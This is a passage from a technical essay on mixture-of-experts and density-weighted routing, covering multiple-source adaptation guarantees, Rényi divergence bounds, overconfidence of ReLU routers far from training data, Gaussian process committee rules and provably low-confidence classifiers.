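The proof needs the loss to be *convex*, which means that the loss of an average output is never more than the average of the separate losses. Absolute and squared error both have this property. Convexity lets one move the weights outside the loss, so the expression is at most

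$$\sum_x D_\lambda(x) \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k D_k(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}\; \ell\big(h_k(x), f(x)\big).$$

The two copies of $D_\lambda(x)$ cancel. Swapping the order of the sums leaves

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \left[\sum_x D_k(x)\, \ell\big(h_k(x), f(x)\big)\right].$$

The bracket is expert $k$'s average loss on its own domain, which is at most $\epsilon$. An average of such losses is also at most $\epsilon$, which completes the proof.

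The cancellation explains why density is the right weight. An expert may predict badly on inputs from other domains, but the rule weights its output in proportion to how common the input is in the expert's own domain, and errors on inputs that are common there would already have raised its average loss.

The proof assumes convexity, so it does not apply to the earlier steering example, where the average of two good angles is a bad one.

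### One rule for every mixture

A designer rarely knows the shares in advance, and they may change over time. The main theorem shows that for any $\delta > 0$, there is still a single choice of $z$ for which the average loss is at most $\epsilon + \delta$ on *every* mixture of the source domains. The system doesn't need to be retrained when the mixture changes, or to know what the new mixture is. This supports the intuition about mathematics and history experts that Wong and colleagues dispute for soft routing, though their work concerns calibration rather than average loss.

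The theorem uses a slightly altered rule. If $U$ is the uniform distribution over the possible inputs and $\eta$ is a small positive number, expert $k$'s weight becomes

$$\frac{z_k D_k(x) + \eta\, U(x)/K}{\sum_j z_j D_j(x) + \eta\, U(x)}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. On the mixture whose shares happen to equal $z$, the convexity argument still works, and the uniform term adds at most $\eta M$ to the loss.
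2. Some $z$ makes the system's loss nearly equal across domains, so that no domain's loss exceeds the loss on that mixture by more than a small amount $\eta'$.
3. The loss on any other mixture is an average of the losses on the separate domains, so it is at most $\epsilon + \eta M + \eta'$. Setting $\eta = \delta/2M$ and $\eta' = \delta/2$ gives $\epsilon + \delta$.

The second step is the hardest. It uses an adjustment that multiplies each $z_k$ by the system's current loss on domain $k$, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives more influence to domains where the system does badly. If the adjustment leaves some $z$ unchanged, the losses must be equal, apart from a small correction. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a $z$ exists, provided that the adjustment is continuous in $z$.

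The uniform term prevents such jumps. If only expert A's domain could produce an input, then without the term A's weight on that input is $z_A D_A / z_A D_A = 1$ for every positive $z_A$, but $0/0$ when $z_A = 0$. With the term, the weight continuously approaches an equal share as $z_A$ approaches zero. The term also gives all experts equal shares wherever every density is zero.

Even knowing that a good $z$ exists, the designer still has to find one. Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017), in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, point out that general methods for finding such fixed points can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of domains. They instead minimise the largest amount by which any domain's loss exceeds the loss on the mixture with shares $z$. Their algorithm could in principle stop at a poor solution, but the designer can detect this because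 the best achievable value is known to be close to zero. In their tests, the algorithm reached that value.

Designers who don't want to search for $z$ can use one of two simpler rules with a weaker guarantee. They can weight by density with equal $z_k$, or route each input to the expert with the highest density. Mansour and colleagues' result bounds the loss of both rules by $K\epsilon$ on a mixture of the sources, so four experts that each have an average loss of 0.01 would have a combined loss of at most 0.04. The argument for hard routing doesn't need a convex loss because it never averages two outputs, so it would cover the steering example.

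### Targets that are not mixtures

All this concerns familiar inputs in new proportions. To cover other targets, Mansour and colleagues measure how far a target $P$ lies from a source mixture $Q$ with the *Rényi divergence*, which depends on a parameter $\alpha > 1$. Its exponential is

$$d_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \left[\sum_x \frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}.$$

It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows when $P$ puts weight on inputs that are rare under $Q$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity it becomes the largest ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ at any input. With $d_\alpha$ taken for the closest source mixture, and leaving out the small $\delta$, the loss on the target is at most

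$$\big(d_\alpha\, \epsilon\big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}} M^{\frac1\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.01\, d_2}$. It reaches 0.5 at $d_2 = 25$. At $d_2 = 100$ it reaches 1, the largest possible loss, so it gives no information.

In the example of two experts on a line, a shift of two standard deviations is enough to make the guarantee weak. Suppose the target follows $N(-m, 1)$, which is $m$ units to the left of expert A's distribution and further still from B's. The closest source mixture is then A's distribution alone, and $d_2 = e^{m^2}$, which passes 100 when $m$ is about 2.15. Choosing the best $\alpha$ for each shift helps somewhat. If the average loss on familiar inputs is 0.01, the bound on the target's average loss is then 0.13 at a shift of one unit and 0.59 at two, and it stops guaranteeing anything just after three.

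The actual loss could be much lower than the bound, but no better bound of this type is available. Mansour and colleagues prove this with a case in which all the sources are identical and so are all the experts, so any sensible way of combining the experts returns the same answer. They then build a target by making the inputs that the expert gets wrong more common. If the expert errs on 1% of its domain, it has an error rate of 50% on a target where those inputs are 50 times as common. The $d_2$ of that target is at most 26, and the bound for $d_2 = 26$ is 51%.

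This construction matters for safety because the target contains no unfamiliar inputs. Each input has the same density under the expert's training data as before, and only the frequencies of the inputs have changed. An alarm that checks the familiarity of one input at a time would therefore not detect the change.

### Domains that disagree about the answer

So far, the correct answer to an input has not depended on the domain, but for dates it can. The string 03/04 means 4 March in American documents and 3 April in most European ones. If the string is equally common in both, density weighting splits the weight evenly, and no rule that sees only the string can do well on both kinds of document.

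Mansour and colleagues show that if the correct answers for each of the $K$ sources differ from the target's by at most $\tau$ on average over the target inputs, the bound rises by at most $K\tau$. With five sources and a $\tau$ of 0.02, the increase could be as large as 0.1, which is ten times an $\epsilon$ of 0.01. The result needs some further conditions on the loss, which absolute error meets.

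For systems that give a probability to each possible answer, Hoffman and colleagues removed the assumption that the domains agree. Their weights use the joint density of the input and the candidate answer, $D_k(x, y)$, instead of $D_k(x)$, and the bound of $\epsilon + \delta$ then holds on every mixture. But the resulting probabilities may not add up to one. After rescaling, the loss can again be as high as $\log K$ when the domains disagree, which is no better than with fixed weights.

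### Experiments

Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks where the densities had to be estimated. In the first, the experts predicted ratings from the text of product reviews in four domains (books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware), with 2,000 reviews each. The densities came from simple language models based on pairs of adjacent words. The second task was to read digits from three collections: the house numbers from the earlier density experiments, handwritten digits (MNIST) and a smaller set of digit images (USPS). The third was to recognise 31 kinds of office object in pictures from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera. The table gives results for each task on test data from all its domains combined.

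| Task | Measure | Best single expert | Equal average | Density-weighted | One model trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ratings | Squared error (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.74 | 1.61 | not tested |
| Digits | Accuracy | 84.2% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 93.3% |
| Office objects | Accuracy | 69.9% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 79.3% |

The digit results show why weighting matters most when the experts are narrow. The network trained on MNIST read 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly but only 15.7% of house numbers. The combined system scored 98.8% on MNIST and 91.4% on house numbers, close to the network trained on each collection. It also roughly matched a single network trained on all three collections, without retraining the experts. On reviews from two domains in varying proportions, weighting by training density beat a fixed average that used the true proportions.

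The theorem does not fully cover the image experiments, because the densities did not share a set of coordinates. Hoffman and colleagues estimated each domain's density from the features of that domain's own network. The choice of $z$ may have corrected part of the mismatch, since it can rescale each expert's density by a constant.

These targets were all mixtures of the sources, but Mansour and colleagues had earlier tried some that were not. In an artificial test, they placed four bell-shaped clusters at the corners of a square. One source covered three of the corners and the other covered a different three, while the target covered all four equally, which no mixture of the two sources can do. Each expert misclassified at least one corner, but the density-weighted rule used the appropriate expert in each, and its error rose and fell with the Rényi divergence, as expected from the bound.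 However, the target differed only mildly from a mixture of the sources. Its density is nowhere more than 1.5 times that of an equal mixture of the two, so the theory guarantees a loss of at most $1.5\,\epsilon$.

In a harder test, Mansour and colleagues trained two experts on reviews from one product category each, for example DVDs and books, and tested them on an even mixture of reviews from the other two categories. The weighted combination did significantly better than either expert. This is encouraging, but they did not compare it with an equal average, which can also beat every single expert, as the table shows. The vocabulary was limited to 3,900 words found in all four categories, so the experts could have seen almost everything in the test reviews during training.

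### Extensions since 2024

Recent work has extended these guarantees to large models and to other ways of choosing the weights. *Domain Adaptation for Robust Model Routing*, by Dann, Mansour and colleagues, treats the choice between specialised models as a multiple-source problem. Their later paper, *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (2025), describes a router that sends each input to a single model. They prove that on any mixture of the source domains, the router's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable performance) is at most a weighted average of the best regrets in those domains, plus a term that shrinks as source data grows.

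*Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) weights sources by the probability that a person's recorded characteristics came from each, and tests how well this works when the target is not an exact mixture. In one of its simulated cases, averaging all the sources equally gives a regression coefficient near zero because the effects in different sources cancel out, as in the two-input example.

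In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study models that generate text. They measure loss by how far the system's distribution over texts is from the true one. If three experts each cover a different domain with an error of 0.1, and the domains have no texts in common, any fixed weighting of the experts has a loss of at least $\log(3e^{0.1}) \approx 1.2$ on one of the domains. They prove that a router whose weights depend on the text can do better, with a loss of at most 0.1 on an even mixture of the three domains.

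They also tested two contradictory domains, one with sequences that count up by one and the other with sequences that count down by one. A single model trained on both did poorly, but the router succeeded because it read the whole sequence, which reveals the domain. With three language models of about 1.6 billion parameters each, their router reached a loss of 4.734 per token, compared with 4.829 for one model of the same total size, so its perplexity was about 9% lower.

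The router in these experiments learned its weights rather than calculating them from densities. The proof that training finds a good router assumes the problem is convex, and with a deep network it is not. Cortes and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that training worked anyway. The guarantee, like the one for density weighting, covers only mixtures of the source domains.

### Average loss, accurate densities and overlapping support

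The theorem limits an expert's *average* loss, so the expert can still be wrong every time on some small group of inputs. In the two-expert example, A could meet an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 while failing on every input below −2.33, since these make up 1% of its domain, and its weight there is almost exactly 1. The failures could instead lie within about 0.0125 of zero, where A's training data are densest. The theorem therefore supports premise 2 for whole domains but not for individual inputs. If the rare failures are the dangerous ones, a low average loss gives little assurance of safety unless the loss function penalises them heavily.

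The guarantee also requires accurate densities. Suppose each estimated density is within a factor of two of the true one everywhere. The target can then be up to twice as dense as the closest estimated mixture, and each expert's loss on the estimated version of its domain can be twice its loss on the true one, so the guarantee on a true mixture goes from $\epsilon$ to about $4\epsilon$. Deep density models can be off by far more than a factor of two, as the house-number results suggest. However, errors that multiply every expert's density by the same factor at a given input do no harm, because that factor cancels out of the weights.

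Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) use this cancellation in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*. They train a classifier to predict which domain an input came from and use its probabilities in place of densities. With perfect estimates the two methods give the same weights, but the classifier needs less data and can learn from all the domains at once. Their bound for the classifier grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, whereas their bound for kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability around each training example, grows with $\epsilon^{1/4}$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, $\epsilon^{1/4}$ is about 0.32. However, a domain classifier estimates only how familiar an input is to one domain relative to the others.

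Their experiments also make the earlier results look less secure, because they show that the advantage of density weighting over simple averaging can depend on how one estimates the densities. When they repeated the review test with kernel density estimates, density weighting had a squared error of 1.65 on the four domains together, the same as an equal average. On DVD reviews alone it was worse, at 1.88 compared with 1.75. The domain classifier's errors were 1.59 on the four domains and 1.76 on DVD reviews. Averaged over the digit tests, the classifier raised accuracy from 94.7% to 95.4%.

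Finally, every input in the target must have nonzero probability under at least one source. Otherwise, the Rényi divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The version for estimated densities also requires each estimate to give zero probability to inputs that its own domain could never produce. Hoffman and colleagues state that their estimates meet both conditions. But a Gaussian kernel gives some probability to every input, so the second condition holds only if the true domain does too, which is a strong assumption about photographs.

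Newer methods have a similar requirement. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) also combines weighted sources, and its condition for transfer fails where the weighted source density does not dominate the target's. If one input in a thousand lies outside every source, such inputs add at most $0.001M$ to the average loss, but the theorem does not guarantee a loss below $M$ on any one of them.

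## Relative and absolute familiarity

The guarantees for density weighting do not cover inputs that no source domain could have produced. For those inputs, the safety argument relies on premise 3, that the weights show when no expert is familiar with the input. The density rule alone does not satisfy this premise, because its weights add up to one on every input. They therefore measure only *relative familiarity*, which is how familiar the input is to one expert compared with the others. A warning that no expert is familiar with the input requires *absolute familiarity*, which can be low for every expert at once.

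### Full weight on a foreign input

In the two-expert example, A's training inputs follow $N(0,1)$ and B's follow $N(4,1)$. The input $x = 10$ is ten standard deviations from A's mean and six from B's, and only about two in a billion of B's training inputs would lie so far out. The densities there are

$$p_A(10) = 0.3989\, e^{-50} \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-23}, \qquad p_B(10) = 0.3989\, e^{-18} \approx 6.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

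At $x = 10$, both densities are tiny, but B's is about 80 trillion times A's, so B gets all but about $10^{-14}$ of the weight. At $x = 1$, an ordinary input for A, A gets only 0.982. The weights alone make $x = 10$ look like the clearer case.

An even split of the weights shows only that the two experts are equally familiar with an input, so it doesn't identify unfamiliar inputs. For example, the weights are even at $x = 2$, but that input is not especially strange to either expert, since about one in twenty of each expert's training inputs lies at least as far from their mean.

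The outcome is odder still when the experts' data differ in spread. Suppose B's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, and take $x = -10$, which is on A's side of the line. A's density there is again $7.7 \times 10^{-23}$, while B's is

$$p_B(-10) = \frac{0.3989}{3}\, e^{-(14/3)^2/2} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

B gets about $3 \times 10^{16}$ times as much weight as A, even though its mean is four units further away. A now gets more than half the weight only between −2.67 and 1.67. The tails of a wide bell curve fall more slowly than those of a narrow one, so the widest component gets the most weight far enough out in every direction. This happens even if its width comes from a badly fitted density rather than varied training data.

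The missing information is in the rule's denominator, which is the sum of the two densities. With the original widths, this sum is 0.246 at $x = 1$ and about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ at $x = 10$. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to one, but also removes this difference between the two inputs. A designer could keep the sum and raise an alarm when it is low, but that is the density alarm that fails on house numbers.

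### A background component

One repair puts the alarm inside the weights. The designer adds a third component that stands for everything the experts have not seen and has no expert behind it. Its weight is then the probability that the input came from none of the experts' distributions. Suppose the background has a constant density of 0.001, as it would if it were uniform over an interval 1,000 units long, and the same prior as each expert. With the original widths, the weights become:

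| Input | A | B | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| $x = 2$ | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| $x = 7$ | 0.000 | 0.816 | 0.184 |
| $x = 8$ | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.882 |
| $x = 10$ | 0.000 | 0.000006 | 0.999994 |

A keeps almost all of its weight at $x = 1$, while B's weight drops sharply at $x = 10$. The background starts to outweigh B about 3.5 standard deviations above B's mean. The exact background density matters little in this example, because making it a thousand times lower would only move this point to about 5.1 standard deviations.

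Mansour and colleagues also added a uniform term to the density rule in their proof, but they divided it equally among the experts. At $x = 10$ their version would tend towards giving A and B half the weight each, so the prediction would still come from experts that were trained on nothing like that input.

A background component also brings back the problem of coordinates. For the factory's cubes, a background that is uniform in edge length is not uniform in volume, so choosing a uniform background requires choosing the coordinates in which it is uniform.

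On images, a uniform background would catch very few unfamiliar inputs. It needs 8 bits per dimension because each pixel value has 256 possible levels, whereas the Glow model trained on photographs averaged 2.389 bits on house numbers. The photograph expert would therefore give a typical house number about $2^{17000}$ times the probability that the background gives it. To catch house numbers, the background must be a good model of images in general, like the compressor and the background model in the earlier repairs to density.

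### Scores that grow with the input

Routers that learn their weights often have the same problem without using any densities. A simple softmax router computes its weights from a linear score $s_k(x) = v_k^\top x + a_k$ for each expert $k$. If one multiplies the input by $\alpha$, the ratio of two experts' weights becomes

$$\frac{w_k(\alpha x)}{w_j(\alpha x)} = \exp\!\big(\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)^\top x + a_k - a_j\big).$$

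As $\alpha$ grows, the input moves further from the training data, but the weight of the expert with the largest $v_k^\top x$ approaches 1. Suppose three experts have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and the constants $a_k$ are zero. Their weights are 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25. If the input is ten times as large, the first expert's weight rises to 0.88, and at fifty times it is 0.99995.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the same for classifiers with many layers. ReLU networks replace negative values with zero between layers, which makes their scores piecewise linear. The input space divides into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin can't leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are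 only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on the scores are linear and the argument above applies. The result holds in almost every direction, as long as no region gives two classes identical slopes. It also covers routers, which are classifiers whose classes are the experts.

Dividing all the scores by a constant "temperature", a common way to soften overconfident predictions, only shifts the effect to larger inputs. If the temperature is 10, the input has to be ten times as large to produce the same effect.

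Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the enlarged inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. The theorem does not strictly apply to inputs with a limited range, but even after Hein and colleagues moved the pixels back into the valid range, the ordinarily trained networks were still over 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

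Language models have some protection from this effect. Transformers, the type of network behind most of them, usually normalise an internal vector $h$ before a router reads it. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so $h$ and $\alpha h$ give the same result for any positive $\alpha$. If the vector has $d$ entries, its length after normalisation is $\sqrt{d}$ (leaving aside any learned rescaling). The gap between two experts' scores is then at most

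$$\sqrt{d}\,\lVert v_k - v_j\rVert + |a_k - a_j|.$$

Scaling the input can no longer drive the weights all the way to one and zero, but one expert can still get far more weight than another. With $d = 4096$, equal constants and a difference of length 0.1 between two experts' score vectors, the gap between their scores can reach 6.4, which gives one expert about 600 times the weight of the other. The bound does not make the router less decisive on unfamiliar inputs.

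Normalisation may even remove a useful signal of unfamiliarity. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the later layers of the image networks they examined produced smaller values as inputs became less familiar. A router that receives only normalised vectors cannot use their original length as a warning.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for some training sets, the predictions of an infinitely wide network without layer normalisation grow without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Adding one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the predictions bounded for every training set. In small experiments with finite networks, predictions from networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while predictions from networks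 with it levelled off.

Ziomek and colleagues call this result a certificate of safety for critical tasks, which seems too strong. The bound applies to the average over random starting points for training, and it grows with the size of the training set. It also depends on how training proceeds. They prove that some normalised networks fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. Above all, a bounded output can be wrong. A steering angle that levels off at 20 degrees is better than one that grows to 2,000, but it can still take a car off the road, and it looks the same as a 20-degree output for a familiar input.

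### Committees that return to a prior

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and has each expert output an absolute measure of its uncertainty. *Gaussian processes* are convenient experts for this. For each input, a Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution over the value of an unknown function. Before training, this distribution is a prior with mean 0 and some variance $\sigma_0^2$. Training examples reduce the variance near them and leave it almost unchanged far away.

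Take a prior variance of 1, a single training example measured with a noise variance of 0.1, and a standard rule under which similarity falls off with distance $r$ as $e^{-r^2/2}$. The variance at distance $r$ from the example is then

$$\sigma^2(r) = 1 - \frac{e^{-r^2}}{1.1}.$$

The variance is 0.09 at the training example, 0.67 one unit away and 0.9999 three units away. It depends on the example's location but not its value, so it measures familiarity and would not detect that the right answer had changed. Unlike a density weight, it does not depend on the other experts. The designer's similarity rule does affect it, since a rule that treated distant inputs as similar would keep the variance low much farther from the example.

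The cost of training a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so researchers split large data sets among many of them and combine the predictions. Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, compare four ways to do this. If expert $k$ predicts mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, all four fit the form

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_k \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_k^2} + \frac{c}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_k \frac{\beta_k\, \mu_k}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

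Here $\beta_k$ is the expert's weight and $c$ corrects for the prior. The table gives both for $K$ experts, and the combined variance in two cases with two experts and a prior variance of 1.

| Rule | $\beta_k$ | $c$ | Expert variances 0.1 and 0.9 | Both expert variances 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | $1$ | $0$ | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| Generalised product | $1/K$ | $0$ | 0.180 | 1 |
| Bayesian committee machine | $1$ | $1-K$ | 0.099 | 1 |
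| Robust committee machine | $\tfrac12 \log(\sigma_0^2/\sigma_k^2)$ | $1-\sum_k \beta_k$ | 0.088 | 1 |

In the first case, one expert has useful data near the input and the other has almost none. The plain product adds their precisions (the reciprocals of their variances) to get $10 + 1.11 = 11.11$, or a variance of 0.090. All four rules rely mainly on the better-informed expert.

In the second case, neither expert has any relevant data, so the combined variance should be the prior variance of 1. The plain product instead gives a precision of $1 + 1 = 2$, and so a variance of 0.5. With a hundred such experts, the variance would be 0.01. Each expert's prediction includes the prior, and the product counts the prior once per expert, as if each copy were fresh evidence. With $K$ experts, the Bayesian committee machine removes the $K-1$ surplus copies.

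The robust version also weights each expert by how much it reduces the *entropy* of the prior. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant, so the weight is $\tfrac12(\log\sigma_0^2 - \log\sigma_k^2)$. In the first case, the experts get weights of 1.15 and 0.05. An expert whose variance equals the prior's gets a weight of zero. Unlike the density rule's weights, these can all be zero at once.

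The adjustment matters most at the edge of the data. Suppose 100 experts each have a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 0.99, barely different from the prior. The ordinary committee machine combines them into a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.50. That would be right if each expert had independent evidence, but experts extrapolating from neighbouring data usually share their errors. The robust version gives a mean of 0.025 and a variance of 0.995, which is almost exactly the prior.

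Deisenroth and Ng tested the rules on arrival delays of US flights in 2008, with two million training flights split at random among 8,192 experts. The robust committee machine had a typical error of 34.4 minutes, compared with 35.5 for both products and 55.8 for the ordinary committee machine. The two products always predict the same mean, so their log losses, 26.3 for the plain product and 8.6 for the generalised one, differ only because of their variances. The test flights immediately followed the training flights in the records, so the experiment did not test inputs far from the training data.

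None of the four variance formulas includes the experts' means, so the combined variance doesn't increase when confident experts disagree. If one expert predicts 1 and the other −1, each with a variance of 0.1, every rule returns a mean of 0. The plain product gives a variance of 0.05, half that of either expert, and the two committee machines give about the same. In the earlier steering example, the committee would steer into the obstacle with more confidence than either expert had in its own route. A mixture, which treats the two predictions as alternatives, would give a variance of 1.1.

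### Disputes over the committees

Cao and Fleet (2015) soon reported, in *Transductive Log Opinion Pool of Gaussian Process Experts*, that they could not replicate the robust committee machine's performance, especially on measures that take uncertainty into account. On data from a simulated robot arm, its standardised log loss (lower is better) was 1.51, against −0.54 for the generalised product. On British flat prices, the scores were 1,368 and −0.20.

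Cao and Fleet also justified the generalised product by showing that, if the weights add up to one, it is the distribution closest to the experts' predictions, as measured by a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike the committee machines, this derivation does not require the experts to have separate data and the same prior, so it would suit experts trained by different organisations.

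Liu, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Robust Bayesian Committee Machine for Large-scale Gaussian Process Regression*, then proved that the problem was systematic. As the data and the number of experts grow together, the variances of the plain product and both committee machines shrink to zero, even if noise keeps the true variance well above zero. The generalised product converges to the correct variance if each expert has a random sample of the data, but its variance stays too large if each has its own region. They also noted that the robust version fails with a single expert, when it should return that expert's variance unchanged. If the expert's variance is 0.1, it gets a weight of 1.15 and the committee's variance is 0.088.

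To repair this, Liu and colleagues train one global expert on a random sample of all the data. They train every other expert on its own portion plus that sample, and use the global expert's prediction in place of the prior in the correction. They proved that this version converges to the truth. Far from the data, its predictions still return to the prior, because the predictions of all its experts do.

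In a test with 1.8 million electricity records, the old and new versions were almost equally accurate, with standardised squared errors of 0.0027 and 0.0024, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. On a log loss where that guess scores about zero, the new version scored −1.3 and the old one 85.7, because the old version's error bars were far too narrow. Errors were larger on a set of song recordings, which form tight clusters. The robust version had a squared error of 1.34, worse than guessing the average, while the new version scored 0.73.

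Cohen, Mbuvha and colleagues (2020) point out in *Healing Products of Gaussian Processes* that Liu and colleagues combined predictions of the noisy measurements, whereas Deisenroth and Ng combined predictions of the underlying function. This difference explains part of the conflict. Suppose 100 experts all know the function exactly, and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.25. Multiplying their predictions for the measurement counts the noise 100 times and gives a variance of 0.0025. Combining their predictions for the function first, then adding the noise once, gives the correct variance of 0.25.

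This explanation rescues some of the original results. It does not seem to account for Cao and Fleet's findings, because their formulas also combine predictions of the function. Cohen and colleagues themselves still found faults in the robust version. Its mean behaved erratically where the data thin out, even with 20 examples per expert. Their repair uses a softmax over the experts' variances:

$$\beta_k = \frac{e^{-T\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_j e^{-T\sigma_j^2}}.$$

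A large $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the expert with the smallest variance. With $T = 100$ and expert variances of 0.1 and 0.9, the committee's prediction is the first expert's. This gave sensible results with as few as two examples per expert. Over seven data sets, the average log loss was 0.354, compared with 0.464 for the robust version and 0.350 for Liu and colleagues' repair, which needs about eight times as much computation per prediction.

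These weights add up to one, like the density rule's, yet the committee still returns to the prior. When both expert variances are 1, each expert gets half the weight, and the combined variance is 1. Relative weights do no harm here because the predictions they combine include their own absolute uncertainty. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the safety argument needs, because the warning can come from the selected expert instead of from the weights. In the two-expert example, B could safely have all the weight at $x = 10$ if its output there had a suitably wide error bar.

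### Low confidence by construction

Gaussian processes are poorly suited to images, however. Cohen and colleagues' best committee correctly classified 91.2% of handwritten digits, each compressed to 20 numbers. A small ordinary network classified 99.5% correctly in Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019). Their method keeps the ordinary network and adds a background component.

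Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the network's probability for class $y$, and let there be $C$ classes. Meinke and Hein fit one density, $p_{\text{in}}$, to the training inputs and another, $p_{\text{out}}$, to a huge and varied collection of small images from the web. The system's final probability is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\, q(y \mid x) + \rho\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/C}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \rho\, p_{\text{out}}(x)},$$

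where $\rho$ sets how common foreign inputs are relative to familiar ones, and equals 1 in their experiments. This is soft routing with two experts, one of which always gives every class the same probability. Where $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$, the system's confidence falls to $1/C$, even if the network itself is certain.

Both densities are sums of bell curves, and the guarantee requires every curve in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every curve in $p_{\text{in}}$. Suppose, in one dimension, that there are ten classes, that the network is always certain of its answer, that $p_{\text{in}}$ is $N(0,1)$ and that $p_{\text{out}}$ has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. The system's confidence is 0.78 at the centre, 0.15 at $x = 3$ and 0.102 at $x = 4$. If the widths are swapped, its confidence at $x = 4$ is 0.998. The widest component dominates far from the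 data, as B did at $x = -10$, so during training Meinke and Hein keep the curves in $p_{\text{out}}$, which represents ignorance, at least twice as wide as those in $p_{\text{in}}$.

Their theorem gives, for any chosen $\epsilon > 0$, a distance from the training data beyond which no class gets a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/C$. A second result limits the confidence throughout a ball of inputs. They used it to find balls around images of random noise in which their system's confidence could not exceed $1.1/C$, and searched those balls for the images on which other methods were most confident. The table shows results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The methods include *outlier exposure*, which trains a network to have low confidence on web images, and a method from Hein and colleagues, which trains it to have low confidence throughout the neighbourhood of chosen outlier images.

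| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, worst-case noise | AUROC, CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.6% | 0.000 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.6% | 0.000 | 0.828 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 0.000 | 0.953 |
| Hein and colleagues' training | 6.1% | 0.999 | 0.869 |
| Meinke and Hein's densities | 5.8% | 1.000 | 0.942 |

An AUROC of zero means the method gave virtually all of these noise images higher familiarity scores than the real photographs. Outlier exposure did this even though it had the best score on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. How well a method detects natural images evidently doesn't predict how it performs in the worst case.

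Hein and colleagues' training gave near-perfect results on noise but did no better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein's system did well on both, but it also learned from web images, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than outlier exposure, which has no guarantee. The proof covers inputs far from the training data, where a person would probably notice the problem too, and adds little for inputs just outside that data.

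The densities also don't change the ranking of the classes. A system that reports only its top class would return the same answer as before, without showing that its confidence had dropped from 99% to 10%. A later step has to check the confidence and respond to it, and the best threshold for declining to answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When a prior is a safe fallback

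The predictions of some ordinary networks move towards a prior without being designed to. Kang and colleagues tested networks on eight image and text data sets and found that predictions tended to approach the *optimal constant solution* as inputs became less familiar. This is the single answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

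Their explanation is that the weights in a network's later layers respond strongly to patterns common in training and weakly to others. An unfamiliar input therefore produces a small signal, so the output depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which are close to the best constant answer.

This is compatible with Hein and colleagues' result because the two concern different inputs. Enlarging an input makes the signal inside a ReLU network grow, whereas the sketches, rotated digits and other unfamiliar inputs in Kang and colleagues' tests made it shrink. The drift is a tendency with known exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift is reliable.

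Even when a network does revert to a constant answer, that answer may not be safe. If 95% of the scans in a hospital's training data are healthy, a network that reverts to the class frequencies will give a scan unlike any it has seen a 95% chance of being healthy, even though a doctor needs to look at it. The constant answer would also depend on which expert the router chose. An expert trained on data from a specialist clinic where only 40% of scans are healthy would revert to 40%, and on an unfamiliar scan the density rule might strongly favor either expert for no good reason.

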